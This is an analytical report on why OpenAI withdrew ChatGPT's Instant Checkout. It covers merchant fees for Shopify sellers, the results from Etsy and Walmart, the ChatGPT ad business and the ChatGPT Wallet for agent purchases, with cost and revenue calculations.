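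Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, said at the conference on 3 March that "about a dozen" of its merchants were selling through AI tools. That count included Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as well as ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. About a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that the total for ChatGPT alone was closer to 30 and rising, according to the firm's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

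These numbers conflict, because the March count for three chatbots should not be lower than the February count for one of them. Finkelstein may have used an old figure, or the 30 may have included shops that had signed up but were not yet selling. The difference hardly matters, because even 30 shops would be only 0.003% of the million merchants OpenAI had promised.

Finkelstein said access was limited because Shopify was waiting for AI companies to open their chatbots to more shops, according to Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026). He had an interest in blaming them, since the other explanations were that Shopify's merchants weren't interested or its software wasn't ready. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* supports his account, reporting that OpenAI had to connect each retailer individually. Shopify's Agentic Storefronts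 had reduced the merchant's part of the work to a few settings, but that could not speed up OpenAI's part.

Product data, which had already delayed the rollout in January, was another obstacle. The Information reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were still looking for better ways to standardize it. Errors in the data do less harm when ChatGPT only provides a link. If it shows an old price for a pair of boots, the shopper sees the current price and available sizes on the store's page. With Instant Checkout, the shopper chose from ChatGPT's listing without visiting the store's page, and might learn only at the end that the total was higher or that the merchant's system had declined the order.

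Forrester called the lack of inventory planning "a big miss". Chatbots usually had data on what a merchant sold on its website, but not on which stock the merchant wanted to sell through the chatbot. So they showed out-of-stock items, as well as exclusive products the merchant had never meant to sell there.

On 10 February The Information reported that OpenAI also had not decided how to handle sales tax, which varies from state to state. Tech Brew (2026) added that OpenAI was reworking how it handled card data, which could make it easier to use payment processors other than Stripe.

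Sales tax probably did little to hold back the sellers OpenAI had already signed up, so it does not explain why Instant Checkout sold so little. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax* points out that Etsy and Shopify processed their own transactions, including the tax, and that OpenAI's terms made merchants responsible for their sales. But Ann Gehan of The Information argued that ChatGPT would probably need more big brands, and that OpenAI might then have to process more of each transaction itself. It would have needed systems to collect and pay the tax, staff who understood the rules, and a way to handle state audits, which would have made a larger Instant Checkout more expensive to build.

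### What Etsy and Walmart sold

The Information reported on 4 March, citing one person familiar with the project, that OpenAI's staff had realized people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. Taken alone, that is weak evidence about what shoppers wanted, since sales could have been low simply because there was little to buy. So few merchants were taking part that someone who asked ChatGPT for a tent in February would seldom have seen one with a "Buy" button.

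Etsy and Walmart are a better test because they had plenty to sell. Etsy offered millions of items from the first weeks, but a spokesperson told Modern Retail (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026) that the company had not seen a large volume of sales. Etsy was not very surprised, since many people were new to shopping in ChatGPT. It still valued the shoppers who clicked through from ChatGPT's recommendations to its website.

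Walmart began selling through Instant Checkout in November 2025, offering about 200,000 products according to Albu (2026) in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT was about a third of the rate when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website.

At launch, OpenAI had promised merchants the opposite, justifying its fee by saying that the feature made a purchase more likely. Danker's comparison is the strongest evidence about Instant Checkout's performance, but the products Walmart sold in the chat may have differed in price or popularity from those that required a click. Walmart did not assign shoppers at random, and those who clicked through to its website had already shown some interest, so they may have been readier to buy. These differences could account for part of the gap, but they would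 have to be very large if Instant Checkout in fact made a purchase more likely. Danker was also promoting Walmart's replacement for Instant Checkout, which uses the company's own assistant, Sparky.

EMARKETER's *ChatGPT pivots to third-party apps in checkout retreat* gives a lower but less useful figure. Crediting The Information, it says shoppers clicked ChatGPT's "Buy" button less than 1% of the time, and compares this with conversion rates of 3% to 4% for ordinary online stores. A click is not a completed purchase, so the two percentages measure different things. EMARKETER also does not specify what the 1% is a share of. If 100 people each see ten products with a "Buy" button, and one person clicks one of them, the rate is 1% of the people but 0.1% of the products shown.

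Surveys suggest that buying through any chatbot was unusual. In March 2026 Forrester asked regular chatbot users in the United States, Britain and Canada what they used chatbots for. The most common uses were asking general questions and researching products, and the least common was completing a purchase. Instant Checkout was open only to Americans, so the result partly reflects that British and Canadian respondents could not use it.

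Shoppers who found products in ChatGPT were willing to buy on stores' own websites. In *Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened* (Sagan, 2026), Kurt Elster, whose agency builds and runs Shopify stores, said that visitors from ChatGPT bought more often than those from other referring sites. He was speaking only about his clients' stores, but his account is consistent with Etsy's and Walmart's.

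### Why shoppers left the chat to pay

Danker's explanation was that people want to buy several things together. He told WIRED they feared they would receive "five boxes when they actually just want it all in one". A shopper might already have batteries and cereal in a Walmart cart when ChatGPT recommends a toaster. With Instant Checkout, the toaster would have been a separate order, while on Walmart's site the shopper could add it to the cart and pay once.

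OpenAI had promised carts with several items at launch. In March 2026 Google announced that shoppers could add several items to a basket and link their loyalty memberships, two features that OpenAI had not fully delivered, according to Mishra.

The one-item limit probably hurt Walmart more than Etsy. Households often buy groceries and cleaning products in bulk, but a person looking for a handmade mug may want only the mug. Etsy's sales were therefore most likely low because shoppers were unfamiliar with the checkout. EMARKETER thought that few consumers knew or trusted it. Forrester similarly said that a store can easily lose a customer's patience or trust at the last step of a purchase.

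Missing discounts gave people a more practical reason to leave. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would need coupons, promotions, the retailer's loyalty program, live stock information and in-store pickup, among other things, before it was "ready for prime time". In March, Modern Retail concluded that it "never got there". A shopper with a 15% coupon for a $100 coat would have paid $85 on the store's website but $100 in the chat, and could not have used the chat to arrange to pick it up that afternoon.

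Most of these faults were fixable. OpenAI could have added carts and coupons, and people might have become used to paying in ChatGPT. The poor results mattered because fixing the faults would have taken a lot of work, and OpenAI had little evidence that shoppers would use the improved version.

### Retailers wanted to keep their customers

Retailers had their own reasons to prefer an alternative to Instant Checkout. An Etsy spokesperson told CNBC that Instant Checkout mainly gave the company information after a purchase, while an app could show it earlier what shoppers were looking for, according to Mishra. Etsy also wanted more control over how its sellers and their goods appeared.

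Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, described retailers' worry to Modern Retail: "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base". A retailer that sells a coffee machine on its own site can also suggest filters, beans and a better grinder. If ChatGPT handles the sale, the retailer may sell only the machine, with no chance to suggest anything else.

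The grocery delivery company Instacart had let people pay through its ChatGPT app since December 2025, according to The Decoder, but it told Modern Retail that it saw chatbots as a place to find products rather than to complete a purchase. A one-item checkout would have been nearly useless for a week's groceries, and Instacart said its own website could handle substitutions, dietary preferences and current stock across a large basket.

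OpenAI's stated reason, flexibility, fits these complaints well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps* also reports that OpenAI promoted apps as a way to give merchants more control. But merchants' wish for control cannot explain the timing, because Etsy and Walmart knew in the autumn of 2025 that shoppers would pay inside ChatGPT and joined anyway. Retailers accept much stricter limits on Amazon because it brings them so many sales. If Instant Checkout had brought Etsy and Walmart many sales, they would have had a good reason to accept its limits too.

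### Did merchants' resistance to the fee force the retreat?

There is a reasonable case that the fee played a part. Shopify merchants had to opt in to ChatGPT's checkout because of the fee, while Google's and Microsoft's were on by default and cost nothing extra. In January Shopifreaks predicted that merchants might favor the chatbots that took no cut, which would leave ChatGPT with fewer products. Some merchants had already complained that the fee would reduce their margins, according to The Keyword. After OpenAI dropped the fee, Shopify turned ChatGPT on by default for its merchants.

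However, none of the companies involved gave the fee as a reason. OpenAI cited flexibility, Finkelstein cited limited access, Danker cited separate orders, and Etsy cited shoppers' habits and its wish for control. Companies seldom publicly discuss the prices they agree with partners, so their silence doesn't prove that the fee played no part, but the other evidence against the claim is stronger.

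Merchants who had not yet been offered checkout could not have turned it down over the fee. The Information described the delays with product data on 8 January, almost two weeks before the 4% rate became known, and OpenAI was still connecting retailers one by one in the following weeks. The day before OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, Shopify said it expected thousands more merchants to go live, which it is unlikely to have said if large numbers were turning the offer down.

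OpenAI charged the fee to merchants and promised that shoppers' prices would stay the same. Unless merchants raised their prices to cover it, the fee cannot explain why shoppers left the chat to pay.

The three groups of sellers also had different terms, but none is known to have sold much:

| Sellers | Goods on offer | Result | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy | Millions of items | No large volume of sales | None for sellers at first; Etsy's own terms not public |
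| Walmart | About 200,000 products | Conversion about a third of the rate on its website | Not public |
| Shopify merchants | Goods from about 12 to 30 shops | No sales figures published | 4%, reportedly after a 30-day trial |

Etsy is the most informative case because its sellers offered millions of items and paid no fee. If the 4% had been the main obstacle, Instant Checkout should have done well there. Walmart may have paid OpenAI a commission, but Danker's complaint about separate boxes would apply whatever the commission was.

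Walmart's result also shows that the fee was small compared with the cost of losing sales. The store in the earlier examples keeps $18.67 of each $70 order after card processing. Suppose a free link to its website would have produced 100 orders, but the "Buy" button produced only 33 from the same shoppers and the others bought nothing. The store would lose the $1,251 it would have kept from the other 67 orders, while the 4% fee on the 33 would cost it $92.

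Few merchants can have paid the fee for long. A shop that took its first ChatGPT order on 26 January would have finished its 30-day trial in late February. It would then have owed the fee for about a week if the feature ended on 4 March, or for four weeks if its "Buy" button remained until OpenAI's announcement on 24 March.

Some merchants started earlier, including Glossier and Skims, which a Shopify spokesperson told Sagan were among the first to test Shopify's chatbot sales in November 2025. If Glossier, for example, took its first ChatGPT order on 15 November and had the same trial, it would have owed the fee from 15 December, or for about 11 weeks by 4 March. Shopify has not published the terms of that test, so they may have paid nothing, or may have paid from the first sale.

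OpenAI also gave up very little revenue by dropping the fee. Even if 30 merchants had each taken 1,000 orders a month at $70 each, a generous assumption, the 4% fee would have brought in $84,000 a month.

Shopify later switched ChatGPT on by default, which suggests that the fee would have slowed growth, since a channel that requires consent reaches fewer shops. But OpenAI stopped charging the fee at about the same time as it stopped processing orders in the chat and connecting shops by hand, so it's impossible to tell from the wider rollout that followed which of the three had been the biggest obstacle.

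The fee may have mattered more because it earned OpenAI too little than because it charged merchants too much. A shop with 100 orders a month at $70 each would have earned OpenAI $280 a month. That would have had to cover connecting the shop, correcting its product data, and building the carts and discounts that retailers expected. With so few people buying in the chat, a 4% commission gave OpenAI little reason to keep paying for this work, though the company has not said that it made this calculation.

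## What do ChatGPT sales cost merchants now, and how does OpenAI mean to earn from shopping?

Shopify merchants now pay OpenAI nothing when a shopper finds a product in ChatGPT and buys it. Since 24 March 2026, shoppers have paid in the merchant's own online store, so a $100 order costs the merchant $3.20 in card processing, compared with $7.20 through Instant Checkout. OpenAI earns money from shopping by selling ads. In November 2026 it also launched a payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, and is taking no cut at first.

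### How a sale has worked since 24 March

Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, announced on LinkedIn that day that the new arrangement was live, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). A shopper who asks ChatGPT for a desk lamp still sees products from Shopify Catalog. Choosing one opens the merchant's store, in a browser window inside the ChatGPT phone app or in a separate tab on a computer. The shopper pays there like any other visitor, and the order still carries Shopify's ChatGPT label.

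The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the merchant's pricing rules, payment methods and checkout settings carry over. A shopper can therefore use a coupon or buy the lamp and its bulbs together, which Instant Checkout did not allow.

Far more merchants can now take part. In January a store had to be in the United States, use Shopify Payments and agree to the fee. By late April ChatGPT could show products from any merchant in Shopify Catalog that sold to American buyers, wherever the store was, according to Shopify's *Agentic Commerce on Shopify: How It Works* (2026). Shopify counted "millions" of such merchants, up from about 30 during the pilot. Brands whose stores run on other software can join through Shopify's Agentic plan, which has no monthly charge, and keep their existing payment processor for ChatGPT orders.

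The same guide says that Agentic Storefronts carries "no transaction fees beyond standard processing rates". Shopify used the same words in its 24 March announcement, according to Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT* (2026), an agency's guide for merchants. OpenAI's help page, *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*, says that users check out on the merchant's store but does not mention fees. Shopify's statement is still good evidence, because under its contract Shopify billed merchants for chatbot sales.

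Some articles still give the old rate. The Keyword's report on the March launch described the new arrangement but also said merchants would pay OpenAI 4% on sales "completed through ChatGPT checkout", which Shopify merchants no longer had. CQL lists a 4% fee after a 30-day trial and says merchants need Shopify Payments, but both were conditions of the pilot. A merchant who budgets for the 4% fee today would overestimate the cost of a $100 sale by $4.

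The 4% fee applied to Shopify merchants using Instant Checkout, not to purchases inside the apps that companies such as Instacart build for ChatGPT. OpenAI is not known to have set a standard fee for those apps.

### Shopify can still add a fee

Shopify's contract of 6 October 2026 includes separate terms for selling through Google, Microsoft and Meta, but none for OpenAI. This fits the current arrangement, in which those three companies can offer a checkout inside their own products, while ChatGPT sends the shopper to the merchant.

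The missing terms are weaker evidence than Shopify's direct statement that no fee applies, because the contract lets a company that offers merchants an app present its terms in the app instead. OpenAI has had an app in Shopify's App Store since September, but that app sells ads and has no part in checkout.

The contract still lets Shopify charge a fee for each chatbot on transactions "that occur as a result of your participation in Agentic Storefronts". Read literally, that could include the sale of a lamp that someone finds in ChatGPT and buys on the merchant's site. If so, Shopify could introduce a ChatGPT fee without bringing back checkout in the chat.

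There is no sign that Shopify plans to do this, and it loses nothing by keeping a clause it doesn't use. It would also have a practical reason to hesitate, because in January it asked merchants for consent wherever a chatbot charged a fee. If it kept to that rule, merchants would have to opt in to ChatGPT, which is now on by default.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, five days before the 4% fee became known, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Labelled ads would appear below the chatbot's answers for American adults using the free version or ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription. Because OpenAI was preparing to sell ads before it had any results from charging Shopify merchants, the failure of Instant Checkout cannot be why it turned to advertising.

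Advertisers usually compare prices by CPM, the cost of showing an ad a thousand times. OpenAI's CPM started at about $60 and fell to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). The $25 figure, from June, is the latest reported price, but what an advertiser pays now depends on an auction. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and the system then auctions the ad space.

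OpenAI's income grew despite the lower price because it sold many more ads. Advertisers could buy ads in one country in April and in 63 by 24 September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*). The following figures are annualized, so they show what OpenAI would earn in a year if sales continued at the same pace.

| When | Annualized ad revenue |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | $1 billion |
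| Before the holiday season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion |

The August figure comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The others come from remarks by Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion run rate may not last, since retailers spend unusually heavily on ads around Cyber Monday.

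Actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much lower than $3 billion. If the annual rate of ad sales rose steadily from zero in February to $1 billion in August and $2 billion in late November, and then stays at $3 billion through December, the year's total will be about $0.9 billion. That is well short of the $2.5 billion OpenAI forecast in April, but about four times the $220 million a year that the 4% fee might have raised.

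### What ads cost a merchant

On 18 September 2026, OpenAI put an app called ChatGPT Ads in Shopify's App Store. Merchants can install it for free, connect their store, set a budget and show their products in labelled ads. According to *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (2026), the app opened first to American merchants, with other countries due from 23 September. OpenAI also introduced sponsored agents, which are chatbots that sellers pay for and shoppers can talk to after clicking an ad.

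Merchants can appear in ChatGPT's answers for free without buying ads. Merchants that do buy ads take a risk they did not take with the 4% fee, because ads priced per thousand showings cost money whether or not anyone buys.

The table shows what an ad would cost per sale at a $25 CPM if orders average $70.

| New orders from 1,000 showings | Ad cost per order | Share of the $70 order |
|---|---|---|
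| 1 | $25.00 | 36% |
| 2 | $12.50 | 18% |
| 5 | $5.00 | 7% |
| 9 | $2.78 | 4% |

The store in the earlier examples, with a 30% margin, keeps $18.67 per order after card processing. It needs two new orders from every 1,000 showings to make money on the ads, because one doesn't cover their cost. The ads would have to bring at least nine new orders per 1,000 showings to cost the store less per order than the 4% fee did.

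Some advertisers seem to have had poor results. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads did not perform. People who are unhappy with an ad are more likely to post about it, so these complaints don't show how the average campaign did. But merchants who lose money on the ads will lower their bids or stop buying, which would reduce OpenAI's future income.

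### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, pay for things on a user's behalf. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on monetization and payments, told CNBC it was "the next step" after helping people find products, as quoted in Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

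Suppose a user who has already added a card to the wallet asks a dot to buy running shoes. The dot finds the shoes and prepares the order, and the user checks the item, the total and the card. The user then approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the dot had permission to buy.

The card network then issues a token to use in place of the card. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the token has its own card number, security code and expiration date. The shop charges the token, and the payment goes to the user's real card. Neither the dot nor the shop sees the real number. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protection in eligible disputes, for example if the shoes are defective. The shop handles delivery and returns as usual.

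Instant Checkout also used tokens, but merchants could accept them only after connecting their systems to ChatGPT through the Agentic Commerce Protocol. A wallet token has the same parts as an ordinary card, so a shop can accept it through its existing checkout. OpenAI therefore no longer needs to connect retailers one by one, which was slow and had kept Instant Checkout small.

OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that shops' websites must avoid accidentally blocking agents, and that their fraud checks must recognize an agent's purchase as legitimate. A shop that treats every automated visitor as fraudulent will turn away customers who buy through agents.

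Shopify had already opened checkout at all eligible merchants to agents working in a shopper's browser, starting on 28 September (PYMNTS, *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents*, 2026). These agents can change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. The feature was on by default, and Shopify's documentation describes no way to turn it off (McSaveney, *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, 2026).

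Few people can use the wallet for now. It is open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who are at least 18 and have a US-issued card from one of the three networks. They are only some of the nearly 100 million people who pay for any ChatGPT plan, out of 1.2 billion weekly users.

OpenAI told users that they would be able to delegate purchases to agents over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). It had already reached an agreement with Visa in June. *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) describes a system in which people could set a spending limit and choose which merchants an agent may use, instead of approving every purchase. For example, a household could let an agent reorder dog food for up to $60 a month.

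OpenAI currently earns nothing directly from these purchases. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNBC it was not taking a cut of transactions to start. CNBC also reported that the purchases could eventually become a new source of revenue.

The wallet's design makes a merchant fee harder to collect than it was under Instant Checkout. A shop that charges a wallet token is paid through its usual payment processor and needs no contract with OpenAI. To take 4%, OpenAI would need an agreement with the shop or with a company that can deduct the fee, such as Shopify. It could also seek payment from card networks or banks, or charge users. OpenAI has not announced any of these.

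### Subscriptions, retailers' apps and Amazon

The wallet may still earn OpenAI some money through subscriptions, if people pay for Pro so that an agent can shop for them. Each extra $20 of subscription revenue equals a 4% fee on $500 of purchases, and OpenAI can collect it without charging merchants. But Pro includes much more than shopping, so probably few people subscribe for the wallet.

Retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT seem to sell better than Instant Checkout did. *Stripe Sessions 2026*, from the Shopify merchants' blog eCommerce Fastlane, reports that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, converts shoppers in ChatGPT at about 70% of the rate on Walmart's website. Instant Checkout converted them at about a third of the website's rate. But shoppers who open Walmart's app may already be more inclined to buy from Walmart than those who saw its products in a list. OpenAI is not known to take a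 commission on sales through these apps.

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The partnership is not known to give OpenAI a commission on Amazon's sales. It has not opened Amazon's store to OpenAI's agents either, and nine months after the agreement Owen named Amazon as a merchant that blocks them.

### Would the fee or an ad earn more from a shopping query?

In January 2026 a commission and an ad looked about equally valuable. If every purchase carried the fee, 1,000 queries at Marketplace Pulse's 2% purchase rate and $70 average order would earn OpenAI

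1,000 × 2% × $70 × 4% = $56.

One ad beside each query, at the $60 CPM reported that month, would earn $60.

Both numbers now look too high. The ad price had fallen to $25 by June. eCommerce Fastlane puts Walmart's conversion rate through Instant Checkout at 1.18%, which suggests that fewer than 2% of shoppers would buy in the chat. The table compares the fee with one ad per query at each price.

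| Queries that lead to a purchase | 4% fee on 1,000 queries | Compared with a $60 ad price | Compared with a $25 ad price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $56.00 | $4.00 less | $31.00 more |
| 1.18% | $33.04 | $26.96 less | $8.04 more |
| 0.5% | $14.00 | $46.00 less | $11.00 less |

At an ad price of $60, the fee earns more than ads only if over 2.1% of queries lead to a purchase. At $25, the threshold is 0.9%. The fall in ad prices has therefore made a commission look better relative to ads, even at Walmart's disappointing conversion rate.

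However, retailers normally measure conversion by visit or by shopper, and one shopper may ask ChatGPT several questions. If each shopper asks three before deciding, a conversion rate of 1.18% per shopper is 0.39% per query, and the fee would earn OpenAI $11 from 1,000 queries. Advertising would still earn $25 from those queries, because OpenAI could show an ad with each one.

The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that every query carries an ad and every purchase carries a fee. OpenAI announced ads only for the free version and ChatGPT Go, and it may not have a suitable ad for every question. The fee assumption is even less realistic, because only about 30 Shopify merchants ever sold through ChatGPT checkout. If one purchase in ten had carried the fee, OpenAI would have earned $5.60 from 1,000 queries at the 2% rate.

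Advertising's main advantage is that OpenAI can sell ads beside conversations that never lead to a purchase from a shop. In its August announcement, OpenAI said people come to ChatGPT to choose business software, learn a language, plan a renovation or look for a job. A software company will pay to advertise to someone choosing software, but OpenAI would earn no commission on Shopify sales from that conversation.

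At $25 per thousand ad showings, the reported $1 billion a year in ad revenue requires 40 billion showings, about ten times the 3.9 billion product queries that Marketplace Pulse assumed. One ad beside each of those queries would bring in only $98 million. Even if the true number of product queries is several times higher, much of OpenAI's ad revenue probably comes from outside shopping.

OpenAI could also charge for both ads and purchases, as Amazon does. A 4% commission would reduce what merchants could afford to bid for ads, as it would have for Google. For the store with a 30% margin, the reduction would be 15%. If ad prices fell by that much, OpenAI would lose $3.75 per 1,000 queries, but it would gain $14 from the fee on the same queries even if only 0.5% of them led to a purchase. So an ad business does not by itself make a commission a bad idea, but OpenAI has difficulty getting people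 to buy where it can collect one.

### Has OpenAI given up commissions or postponed them?

OpenAI has probably postponed fees on ChatGPT purchases. It has replaced the 4% fee with advertising for now, but it is building a payment service that would give it another chance to charge for purchases.

The best evidence that OpenAI has given up commissions is its August 2026 description of its business model, which listed advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for companies and usage-based access to its models, but not a share of sales. A year earlier, the head of ChatGPT had been describing plans to take one. OpenAI similarly went from charging Shopify's merchants for sales in January to selling them ads by September.

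But that list describes how OpenAI was earning money at the time, and the company launched its wallet ten weeks later. If OpenAI had ruled out commissions, it could have told CNBC so, as Microsoft did when it ruled out taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI said only that it would not take a cut to start. That statement is the best evidence that OpenAI has postponed the decision, though it comes from Owen's account of CNBC's report and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. Nayak's job, which combines monetization and payments, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

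Postponing a fee would make commercial sense. OpenAI learned from Instant Checkout that it had little to offer merchants while few people were buying. If agents later placed a large share of orders, merchants would have more to lose by refusing to pay. Merchants that declined Instant Checkout still got a free link to their stores, but if OpenAI told its agents to buy only from shops that had agreed to a fee, those that refused might get nothing. OpenAI has announced no such rule, and currently describes the wallet as something businesses can accept with their existing systems.

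To match the $2 billion a year that ads were bringing in before the holidays, a 4% fee would require $50 billion in annual purchases, or about 714 million orders of $70. That is roughly seven orders a year from each of ChatGPT's paying users, compared with an average of 19.5 for Amazon's customers. Such a volume is conceivable, but it is far out of reach while only American Pro subscribers can use the wallet, so OpenAI may have little to gain by charging now.

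Forrester's analyst had been waiting to see how chatbots would make money from transactions, so the original fee was not a surprise. That is a reason to expect some charge eventually, but not to expect that it would be 4% or that merchants would pay it.

Merchants' ability to block agents limits how much OpenAI could charge. Steele notes that some retailers and service providers already ban AI agents. A retailer that blocks them loses the agents' orders but keeps any customers who are willing to visit its website themselves. Amazon, with its hundreds of millions of buyers, can withstand that loss much more easily than a small shop can. While Amazon blocks OpenAI's agents, shoppers must buy from it themselves, and OpenAI cannot charge for those sales however popular its wallet becomes.

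Shopify's merchants are individually in a weaker position, since browser agents can use their checkouts and they have no documented way to block them. Shopify also has a billing clause it could use to collect a fee from all of them. But OpenAI would first have to reach an agreement with Shopify, which can point out that its merchants paid no extra fee to sell through Google and Microsoft. OpenAI would have a stronger case for a commission if it could show that its agents brought in sales those merchants would not otherwise have had.
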